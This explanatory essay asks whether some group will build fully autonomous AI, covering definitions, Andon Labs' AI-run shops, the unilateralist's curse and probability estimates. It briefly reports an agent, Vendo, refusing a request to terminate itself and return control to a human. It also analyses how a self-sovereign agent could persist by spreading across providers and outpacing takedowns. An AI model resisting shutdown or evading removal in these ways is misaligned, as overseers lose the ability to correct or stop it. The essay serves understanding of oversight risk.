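# Will Some Group Build Fully Autonomous AI? Triggers, Barriers and Consequences for Oversight

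## What a fully autonomous AI system is

A fully autonomous AI system chooses and carries out its actions over long periods without human approval or, in practice, human supervision. The idea became practical with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models with tools for tasks such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Some researchers think nobody should build a fully autonomous agent. Many other writers think such restraint is futile, because one capable group could still decide to build one. The strength of that objection depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Companies already sell systems that meet some published definitions, while no existing system meets others.

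In late 2026, AI agents often complete software work that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and companies run them singly or in large teams. Agents also buy goods, make telephone calls and recruit staff, with more uneven results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty agent products, notes that verbs like "choose" and "pursue", when applied to agents, are shorthand for computation and do not imply human-like intention.

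### One shop, three systems

Suppose the owner of a small online shop pastes last month's sales into a chatbot and asks what to charge for candles. The chatbot only produces text. The owner decides whether to change the price on the website, so a bad suggestion does no harm unless the owner acts on it.

The same model becomes an agent when the owner connects it to the website, the shop's email and a supplier's order page. It can then detect that stock is low, compare suppliers and fill in an order. The human is "in the loop" if the owner has to approve the order before it goes out, and "on the loop" if the agent sends the order itself while the owner watches and can intervene. This looser supervision depends on the owner's attention, and it ends if the owner stops reading the activity log.

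In the fully autonomous version, the owner gives an AI agent some money, asks it to make a profit and leaves. The agent picks the products, sets the prices, answers complaints and pays the bills for months.

Something close to this happened in 2025, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was just a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout, but the agent had to maintain stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. The shop lost money, and Anthropic later reported that employees had talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

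Andon Labs then tried a real shop. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease on premises in San Francisco and left an agent named Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a $100,000 budget, a company payment card and internet access. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours of the shop, Andon Market, and hired the staff.

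Accounts differ on how autonomous the shop is. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson speaks of businesses with no human "decision-makers". According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval but referred a broken checkout tool to its human "Board". Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who left thinking that people still rubber-stamp every decision.

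The best-documented single decision is the dismissal of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reported that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, so staff at Andon Labs prompted the agent to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. If both this account and the post are accurate, the same agent ordered seafood without human involvement and dismissed an employee with several people involved. A single label for the whole system hides how much human involvement varies between decisions.

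### Where the definitions part ways

The older idea of degrees of human control already includes a demanding definition of full autonomy. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue, has a four-step scale. At the lowest step, an application can do nothing further until a user confirms it. At the highest, it acts without human intervention under all conditions, including errors and unexpected events. People decide only whether to use the application and perhaps what goal to give it, such as a self-driving car's destination. An agent that usually works well but needs human help when something goes wrong is not fully autonomous by this definition.

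Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, instead classify systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. In the simplest systems, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. A "router" chooses between branches that a developer wrote, such as sending a complaint to the refund desk or to a standard reply. A tool-calling system chooses a function and its inputs, and a multi-step agent also determines which step comes next and whether to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code. The definition in the text adds that it does so "beyond predefined constraints". Without that condition, every coding agent that writes and runs new code would count as fully autonomous, even though they often do so inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

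For Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, what matters is the part left to the user. They distinguish five roles:

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or is about to do something consequential.
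- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing more.

An agent is fully autonomous when its user is only an observer. The same model with the same tools can operate at any of the five levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a decision developers make rather than a result of capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that runs unwatched in the background all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency.

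In this scheme, a "user" may be another AI system. Lichtenberg reported that Andon Labs already runs its businesses with a lead agent that directs sub-agents for procurement and logistics. If the lead agent approves each purchase, the procurement agent has an approver and falls below the top level, even though no person has seen the order.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, focus on where a system's objectives come from. They borrow three levels from a 1990 model by Zeigler: at the first, a system achieves objectives that someone has set; at the second, it adapts to changes in its environment; at the third, it develops its own objectives. They define full autonomy as the third level without responsible human oversight. This is a much higher standard, but a vague one. An agent told to make a profit will set many smaller goals along the way, such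 as finding a muralist or stocking more candles, and the paper offers no test for when such a goal becomes the system's own. A system can also be dangerous without meeting the standard. According to the paper, an autonomous weapon that only adapts to its surroundings is enough of an existential threat if nobody responsible oversees it.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to draw a line at all. They name four marks that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

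- underspecification, meaning that the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact, meaning that its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, meaning that it behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve a measurable objective;
- long-term planning, meaning that its decisions depend on one another over a long stretch of time.

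Autonomy in the ordinary sense corresponds mostly to directness of impact. Many factory robots are highly autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator. But they repeat a prescribed job inside the factory, so Chan and colleagues do not count them as having agency.

Applied to three systems, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Factory robot on a fixed task | Coding agent that works in a sandbox without approvals | Andon Market |
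|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Not fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous while the sandbox holds | No public sign of code beyond preset limits |
| Feng and colleagues | Arguably fully autonomous | Fully autonomous if the user has only logs and an off-switch | Not fully autonomous: people prompt and review it |
| Adewumi and colleagues | Not fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous | Not fully autonomous: the lab set the goal |
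| Chan and colleagues | Autonomous, without agency | Agentic to a fair degree | Strongly agentic, less so where people carry out its decisions |

Surveys of the field have the same problem. Staufer and colleagues applied the five user roles to products on the market at the end of 2025 and placed browser agents, which operate websites for a user, at the approver and observer levels. Several business platforms also reached the observer level once a customer had deployed an agent that an incoming email or a database change could trigger. Four of the thirty products had no documented way to stop them, whereas Feng and colleagues assume an off-switch. Yet *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium published in September 2026, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation.

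Much of the conflict is over how long a system runs unsupervised. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent at the top of the Index, gives its user little chance to intervene during a query, but the user regains control when the query ends. The same label covers systems that run unsupervised for a few minutes and systems that do so for a few months.

### Autonomy and general intelligence

Discussions of autonomous AI often turn into discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. That definition does not require the system to act unsupervised. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) adds that requirement. It defines AGI by three properties, one for each letter: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). It reserves "full" AGI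 for a system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard no single person would meet.

A system can have one or two of these properties without the rest. A chess program is intelligent in one narrow respect, and the factory robot has autonomy and little else. A strong chatbot is general and competent but waits for its user. Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine all three properties and recommends powerful systems that do not. A group could therefore build a fully autonomous system that is nowhere near AGI. It could also build a system with the breadth and competence of an expert and keep a person in the loop throughout.

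Some researchers link the properties more closely. *Defining AI Agents* summarises a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that runs from AI as a tool, through collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. On this scale, higher levels become available as AGI advances. Feng and colleagues object that strong capabilities are useful at every level of autonomy, including the lowest. Both views can be true, since greater capability may make more levels of autonomy possible without determining which one people choose.

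Aguirre also distinguishes obedient systems, which do what their user wants, from sovereign ones, which follow their own goals and constraints while still acting broadly in the human interest. Obedient systems tend to have low autonomy and sovereign ones high autonomy, and Aguirre sees a tension in the idea of an obedient autonomous agent. Such an agent is possible, though. One left alone for a year to carry out its owner's instructions would be an example. It could be fully autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition, but not under Adewumi and colleagues', because somebody else chose its objectives.

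### Building, deploying and persisting

The claim that some group will create fully autonomous AI runs together three questions, and the answers need not match.

Whether anyone can build such a system is a question about capability. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a study of general-purpose AI, rates supervision and autonomous capability on separate scales. The capability scale draws on properties such as learning during operation, self-modification and self-replication. A system could score high on capability even if a person approves every step, and a simple script could score near the bottom while running unsupervised.

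Deploying a system without supervision is a choice, and often someone other than the developer makes it. The Index gives the example of HubSpot Breeze, a product businesses use to build their own agents. By default, the agents a customer creates need approval for their actions, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it. The group that removes human approval may therefore be a sales department that changes a setting.

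To keep running afterwards, the system needs money, computing power and access to a model. Almost all the products in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, whose developers keep the models on their own or their partners' computers and can withdraw access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Someone still has to pay for the hardware, unless the agent earns enough to cover its own computing and carries on without a human sponsor. Some writers call such an agent self-sovereign.

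Andon Market is far from that. Five months after the press first reported on the shop, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and revenue was well below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate report reproduced by Slashdot. At that pace, the rest would be gone by about spring 2027. A *Fortune* journalist once asked Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, to terminate itself and return control to a human, and Lichtenberg reported that it refused. As long as Andon Labs controls the accounts Vendo runs on, the refusal is little evidence that Vendo could keep itself running.

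On the weakest definition, the prediction that some group will build fully autonomous AI has already come true. By the end of 2025, ordinary software companies were selling agents that finish a task with no approvals and no easy way to interrupt them. Andon Labs now advertises roughly what a middling definition requires, an agent that runs an enterprise for months with nobody supervising. In September 2026 it opened Pion, its platform for running "any company fully autonomously", to a waiting list of outside users. But a person still sets the strategy and the projects so far lose money, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* for the Russian technology site iXBT.

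Under the strictest definition, a fully autonomous AI system has its own objectives, operates without responsible oversight and survives without a sponsor. Andon Market meets none of these conditions, since the lab chose the goal, reviews the serious decisions and put up the money. A sufficiently determined group could stop choosing goals and reviewing decisions tomorrow, but it could not simply decide to make the shop pay for itself, which would require customers to spend more than the agent costs to run.

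## The argument that one willing group is enough

A developer can supervise its own AI system but usually has no control over anyone else's. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala argued that containment by one cautious group may be of limited benefit if another group later builds an AI and deliberately sets it free, for motives that range from profit to desperation. Sotala was responding to the common reassurance that AI will stay safe because its makers will keep it "boxed", with few ways to act on the world.

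According to Sotala, an AI could come to act autonomously in three ways. People could release it deliberately, it could escape, or it could remain formally confined while people follow its advice without checking it. A safeguard against escape does not prevent the other two. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) explains why it is useful to consider several routes. Critics had objected that the usual story of AI catastrophe depends on many specific events, each of them doubtful. Sotala agreed about any single story, but pointed out that several different stories can lead to catastrophe and only one has to come true.

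Sotala concluded only that good confinement methods would not be enough to make AI safe. Inevitability is a much larger claim, and it needs more premises:

1. Several groups can build a system that runs for long periods without human approval or supervision, or soon will be able to.
2. Each group decides for itself whether to release such a system, and each has some chance of doing so.
3. No group, government or agreement can reliably stop another group.
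4. One release is enough, because restraint elsewhere does not undo it.
5. Therefore somebody will almost certainly release one, and restraint by most developers can only delay it.

Whether "almost certainly" follows depends on how many groups there are and how likely each one is to go ahead, and the premises don't give either figure.

### How small chances add up

Suppose there are n groups, each with the same chance p of releasing a fully autonomous system over some period, and each deciding independently. The chance that a given group holds back is 1 − p. The chance that all of them hold back is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, so:

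P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per group | 5 groups | 20 groups | 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If fourteen groups each have a 5% chance of releasing a fully autonomous AI, a release is more likely than not. The chance also accumulates over time, so a single group with a 5% chance every year reaches 40% after ten years.

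Real groups differ, and this makes the argument stronger. If fifty groups each have an independent 2% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If 49 of them would never release it and one certainly will, the average is still 2%, but the chance of a release is 100%. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the least cautious group that has the means, and it is hard to predict from the intentions of a typical developer.

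### What the groups have in common

The formula holds only if the groups are independent, but they buy similar chips, read the same research and operate under overlapping laws. A technical problem that nobody can solve, or an effective control on hardware, would stop all of them at once.

If there is a 30% chance that a shared barrier stops every group, the number of groups matters only in the other 70% of cases. For fifty groups with a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds then falls from 92% to about 65% (0.7 × 92%). Adding more groups cannot raise it above 70%.

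Shared uncertainty has a similar effect. Perhaps nobody yet knows whether running a system without supervision is worth the trouble. Each group has a 10% chance of doing it if it is, and no chance if it isn't. If the two cases are equally likely, the average chance per group is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of fifty groups does it is now about 50%, because half the time no group will.

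The number of groups, n, depends on the definition of full autonomy. The weakest definitions include every business that can switch off an approval setting, while the strictest include only groups that could launch a system able to support itself, and there may be none at present. For the most capable systems, n also depends on how many groups have enough computing power.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects that once some actors can build powerful planning systems, more will become able to over time unless somebody works to prevent it, and that even if many of them are careful, "some plausibly won't be". Carlsmith also cautions, as believers in inevitability tend not to, that the same abstract reasoning applies to many industries and its predictions do not always come true. Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, yet they have not raced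 to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market pressure keep the minimum standard fairly high.

Whether a release will happen "sooner or later" depends on how its yearly chance changes over time. If the chance stays at 5% a year, the total passes 99% within a century. If it starts at 5% and halves every year, the total stays below 10%. Assuming a constant chance means predicting that nobody will learn anything that changes it.

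A serious accident could lower the chance that some group builds fully autonomous AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 70%. It is much less clear that an accident would make the least cautious groups more careful. Carlsmith expected a good number of "warning shots" before any very large failure, but was pessimistic about international coordination and thought that some less responsible actors would use risky systems anyway. Falling costs would also raise the chance by making an attempt affordable for more groups.

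The premise that one release is enough holds for only some systems. The arithmetic includes even an agent that runs for an afternoon before its hosting company closes the account. Andon Labs can shut down its San Francisco shop whenever it likes, so that shop does little to make other people's restraint pointless. A published model that anyone can copy does more, as does an agent that copies itself faster than people can remove the copies.

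### The unilateralist's curse

The group need not be greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that even well-meaning actors will take a harmful step too often if any one of them can take it alone.

Their model has N actors, each considering the same initiative. Its true value to everyone, V\*, may be positive or negative, and nobody knows it. Each actor sees V\* plus a random error and goes ahead if the sum is above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that the error is no larger than x. When the initiative is in fact harmful, the chance that a given actor mistakes it for a good one is p = 1 − F(−V\*), and the chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is:

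P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V\*)^N

The argument has the same form as before, except that p now comes from honest disagreement and doesn't have to be a guess about motives. Even if the groups' average judgement is very accurate, the most favourable judgement determines whether fully autonomous AI is built.

One of their cases is a plan to cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Of the twenty countries with the technology, nineteen decide against the plan, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree. Suppose that the countries' errors in estimating the plan's value are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true value is −1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single country would then wrongly judge the plan beneficial 16% of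 the time. The chance that at least one country goes ahead is about 50% with four countries and 97% with twenty.

The result depends heavily on how visible the harm is. If the harm is twice the size of a typical error, the chance that at least one of twenty countries goes ahead falls to 37%. If it is three times the size, the chance is under 3%. Better evidence about what autonomous systems do could therefore reduce the danger from well-meaning groups even if their number keeps growing.

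Bostrom and colleagues also give real examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly remarking that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have imported rabbits, but only one needed to. The four governments thought to possess the secret of the hydrogen bomb had all kept it, but in the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the bomb's mechanism and published it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy was prolonging the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether they were wrong.

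The curse can also run in reverse. When any one member can block a joint step, the most pessimistic member decides, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. Where one group can release a system, one government can often also hold up an agreement against it.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". An actor who cares about the common good and could act alone should become less willing to do so, to the point where the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They describe several ways to get there:

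- **Sharing evidence.** The actors pool what they know before anyone decides. This may be impractical, and people who have seen all the same facts can still disagree.
- **Discounting one's own optimism.** Each actor asks what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but one of two actors should require 0.54, and one of four should require 1.
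- **Deferring to a procedure.** The actors follow the law or a majority vote, whatever they privately believe. Even a rule that the tallest person decides does nearly as well in the model, because height has nothing to do with optimism.

All of these remedies depend on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries, four of which agree to abide by a vote while the fifth intends to proceed whatever the result. National law has a related weakness, since the country that views the initiative most favourably is also the most likely to permit it. A working version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggested building institutions that make such situations less likely to arise. This remedy differs from the others because it reduces the number of actors who can go ahead alone instead of relying on their judgement.

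#### Would rational groups fall for it?

A group that understood its position would reason that its decision matters only if no other group acts, and that in that case the others have probably seen bad signs. It would conclude that it should hold back even when its own evidence looks good. But if every group always held back for this reason, the others' inaction would reveal nothing about what they had seen, and each group should go back to trusting its own evidence. In the stable solution, a group with a favourable impression goes ahead only some of the time.

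Strategic reasoning can make bad launches much less likely. Suppose fifteen groups each judge a project correctly 75% of the time, good and bad projects are equally common, and missing a good one is as harmful as launching a bad one. If every group follows its own impression, at least one of them will launch a given bad project 99% of the time. If they all reason strategically, a group with a favourable impression goes ahead only about 15% of the time, and the chance that a bad project is launched drops to 43%. Adding more groups barely changes that figure. However, strategic reasoning also means that good projects go ahead about 82% of the time, instead of almost always.

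Armstrong (2012) proved a more general result in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. If identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they could all adopt is also an equilibrium, so no single actor can improve the outcome by departing from it. When that strategy involves chance, though, a single actor can change the probabilities it uses without making the expected outcome worse, so it has only a weak incentive to stick to the strategy.

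So adding more groups does not always push the risk towards certainty. But Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss this kind of strategic discounting, doubt that people can usually manage it. It also works only for groups that want the same thing. A company that keeps the profits and leaves the damage to others has no reason to discount its optimism, and Sotala's 2018 list of those who might free an AI includes criminals and terrorists.

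#### Was unilateral action usually bad?

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would further slow progress by adding to the existing pressures to go along with the group.

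Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that the principle does not clearly pass a "backtest" against history. They suggested that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. They also suggested that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, in which case history would be a poor guide to fields that now reward originality.

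Commenters on the post disagreed about whether modern technology is different. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had stayed home, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some current inventions could settle humanity's future for good. Another replied that people in every age could have said something similar. The post's examples do not resolve the question for autonomous AI, because neither man released something that would keep running after people realised it was a mistake. Semmelweis offered evidence that other doctors could test, and Petrov declined to escalate.

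*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) considers what happens after the first optimistic decision. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch such dangers. Many cities could afford to spray sulphates to cool the climate, but it is hard to imagine one starting a global project over everyone else's objections. On this view, the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, as in rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong thought that future AI would belong to all three. Laws and company rules on AI have multiplied since 2016, but the test is still whether anything can stop one group's decision before it affects everyone else.

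### Making autonomous agents rare, or making them impossible

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, apply this argument to agents that fund their own operation. They consider the objection that cloud companies, platforms or governments will prevent such agents, and reply that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent could spread its operation over several providers and countries and keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet that no bank can close. They also argue that the threat of liability may deter law-abiding developers, but not everyone who launches an agent anonymously, as an experiment or with criminal intent.

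The argument supports a weaker claim. It shows that control leaves such agents possible, and something can stay possible without ever happening. Two conditions that Qu and colleagues set out themselves show what else an agent would need:

- its expected revenue must at least cover its costs, including the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts;
- it must start new copies faster than other people take them down.

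Identity checks and closed accounts make an autonomous agent more expensive to run, and faster detection raises the rate at which its copies are removed. Suppose that each copy starts two new ones a week on average and is removed at an average rate of once a week. In the standard model of random births and deaths, a lineage that starts from one copy has a 50% chance of dying out. If the removal rate rises to two a week, the lineage is certain to die out eventually, although somebody could still launch another. Control that falls short of that rate still makes the agents rarer.

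The reply also assumes that the agent has a model nobody can withdraw. The agent could run an open-weight model on rented hardware or buy access from a service that accepts cryptocurrency, and Qu and colleagues name some services that do. They also assume that the people trying to stop the agent do not work together. Their definition requires only that no single actor can easily shut it down, so an agent could meet the definition and still be shut down by a cloud company, a payment service and two governments acting together.

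Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, partly because it is difficult for one to earn enough. They think this can only delay such agents, since one that makes money only in a narrow field or only occasionally might still earn enough to keep running. They also argue that such agents could matter even if they were rare, as early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) started at the fringe and had lasting effects. This is a fair reason to take even a few such agents seriously, but it has no bearing on whether they will appear.

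### Why published estimates differ so much

Some writers have estimated the chance of advanced AI by multiplying the probabilities of everything that has to happen for it. Carlsmith estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from what the report calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand reasonably well how power works in the real world. The estimate starts with a 65% chance that building such systems becomes possible and affordable. Given that, Carlsmith puts the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%, so the chance of both is 52%.

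Carlsmith assigns probabilities of 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to four further conditions, which range from the difficulty of making such systems safe to the permanent loss of human control. The product of all six probabilities is about 5%, an estimate he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. Only the 52% figure directly concerns whether somebody will build an autonomous system, and it does so only imperfectly, because a system that merely answers questions could qualify as APS.

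Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use a longer chain. Each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
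| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI systems do not themselves cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The ten factors multiply to 0.4%, and two of them cover deliberate slowing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think people will probably not stall the technology, because its promised benefits to the economy and daily life are so large. They also say that an early AGI, still too expensive for general use, might advise people to slow down. Multiplied together, these two factors leave a 63% chance that nobody deliberately causes a decisive delay. If the other 37% acted as a shared barrier in the simple model, the result for fifty groups at 5% each would fall from 92% to 58%. But a delay from 2042 to 2045, which counts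 fully in their estimate, hardly matters to an argument about what happens eventually.

The event they estimate is also far more demanding than one group releasing one autonomous system. It requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at a cost comparable to human labor and on a global scale. A single group does not need cheap robots, low running costs or a worldwide expansion of chip production. Leaving out those three factors raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 9%. The 9% is rough, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the later factors on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, but it shows how much the lower figure depends on the choice of event.

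An estimate of an event's probability depends heavily on whether the calculation requires every step to succeed or only one route. If ten steps are all necessary and each has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 11%. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The two results add up to 100% because each necessary step has a 20% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one step fails is also 89%.

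Either method can mislead. Carlsmith warns that people are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product. They may also judge a premise without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. And the conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. As a partial check, Carlsmith regrouped the argument into three premises and again got about 5%, but acknowledged that familiarity with the first version may have influenced the second. Low and high estimates for the six premises gave results from about 1% to 40%.

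Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend the method by arguing that their steps are generic and leave room for many kinds of AI. They say their only firm technical assumption is that AGI by 2043 would run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories.

Adding up routes has the opposite weakness, which its users mention less often. People are just as reluctant to say that something has no chance at all. Someone who gives each of fifty groups an independent 1% chance, merely to avoid saying zero, implies a 39% chance that at least one will succeed.

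A sensible estimate needs both operations. Let S be the chance that all the shared conditions hold, for example that the technology works and that no barrier stops everyone. Then the chance that somebody releases a system is:

S × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Using Carlsmith's 52% for S and a 5% chance for each of fifty groups gives 48%. Once a few dozen groups have a real chance of going ahead, adding more barely changes the answer, and nearly all the remaining disagreement is about S.

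### The estimates in the light of 2026

The technical parts of these estimates are out of date. In 2021 Carlsmith wrote that existing AI systems lacked planning, an understanding of their strategic situation, or both. The 20% doubt about incentives came mainly from the possibility that systems with both properties would not be very useful. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so most of that doubt has gone, and the 65% estimate for feasibility by 2070 looks too low. The software factors in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain also look too pessimistic, but progress in software gives much less reason to revise what they wrote about robots, power stations or war.

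In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. The experts disagreed widely. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems.

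Many forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow, as were Todd's own. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

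Surveys about general AI have moved in the same direction, though not smoothly. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2060. A similar survey a year later gave 2047. The wording of the question can change the answers as much as a year of progress does. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey in which the median chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2066 was over 30% or over 50%, depending on the phrasing. The median chance of "full automation of labor" by the same year was 3% or 10%.

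More recent forecasts still differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, most experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on whether such predictions can be scored. Lee contrasts this with investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asks about a narrower milestone, AI that can take over the coding at an AI lab. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expects this in 2028. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as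 soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research.

Given the record so far, the later dates are more doubtful than the earlier ones. But all these forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. They provide evidence for the technical part of S but almost none about p, the chance that a group with a capable system will let it run without supervision.

The closest thing to evidence about willingness is a survey of AI researchers described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). More than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. If every group decided for itself, this majority would change little, because the researchers who disagree could staff many projects. It would matter more if it helped produce a law or agreement that the minority also had to obey.

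## Profit, prestige and military rivalry as triggers

Even a group that could run an AI system without supervision needs a reason to do it. Chan and colleagues identify profit, military advantage, and scientific curiosity as motives for building increasingly agentic systems, and successful research also brings prestige. They name two conditions that make such systems more likely. Hardly any regulation covered their development when the paper was written in 2023, and a model can become more agentic as it becomes more capable, even if its designers never planned that.

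### What a business gains by removing the human

Suppose an online retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day. An agent decides each one using ten cents' worth of computing, and an employee then spends two minutes checking the decision. The agent costs $100 a day. The checks take about 33 hours and cost $1,000 at $30 an hour. A competitor that drops the checks does the same work for $100 a day instead of $1,100.

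A competitor that skips the human check is also faster. If the agent takes one minute and the employee's check takes two, each checked request takes three minutes, plus any wait for a free employee. A new model that works ten times faster cuts the agent's time to 0.1 minutes, but a checked request still takes 2.1. Better models therefore increase the incentive to remove the human, even if nobody becomes more tolerant of risk.

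Chan and colleagues add that a system given only a goal can search through more solutions than one that follows a prescribed procedure, and some of those solutions may be better than anything a person would have thought of. Their example is move 37 in the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked confusing but helped the program win. A reviewer who doesn't understand an unusual plan will probably reject it, so requiring approval can block good plans as well as bad ones. The example is weaker evidence about business, though, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while a retailer may need months to find out whether a strange pricing plan was a mistake.

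The advantage lasts only until other retailers drop their checks too. Prices then fall, and customers keep most of the savings. But a retailer that brought the checks back would be the only one paying for them. Sotala expects this pressure to spread to management itself, because a company whose competitors let AI run their businesses will want an AI that is more capable and acts more freely than theirs.

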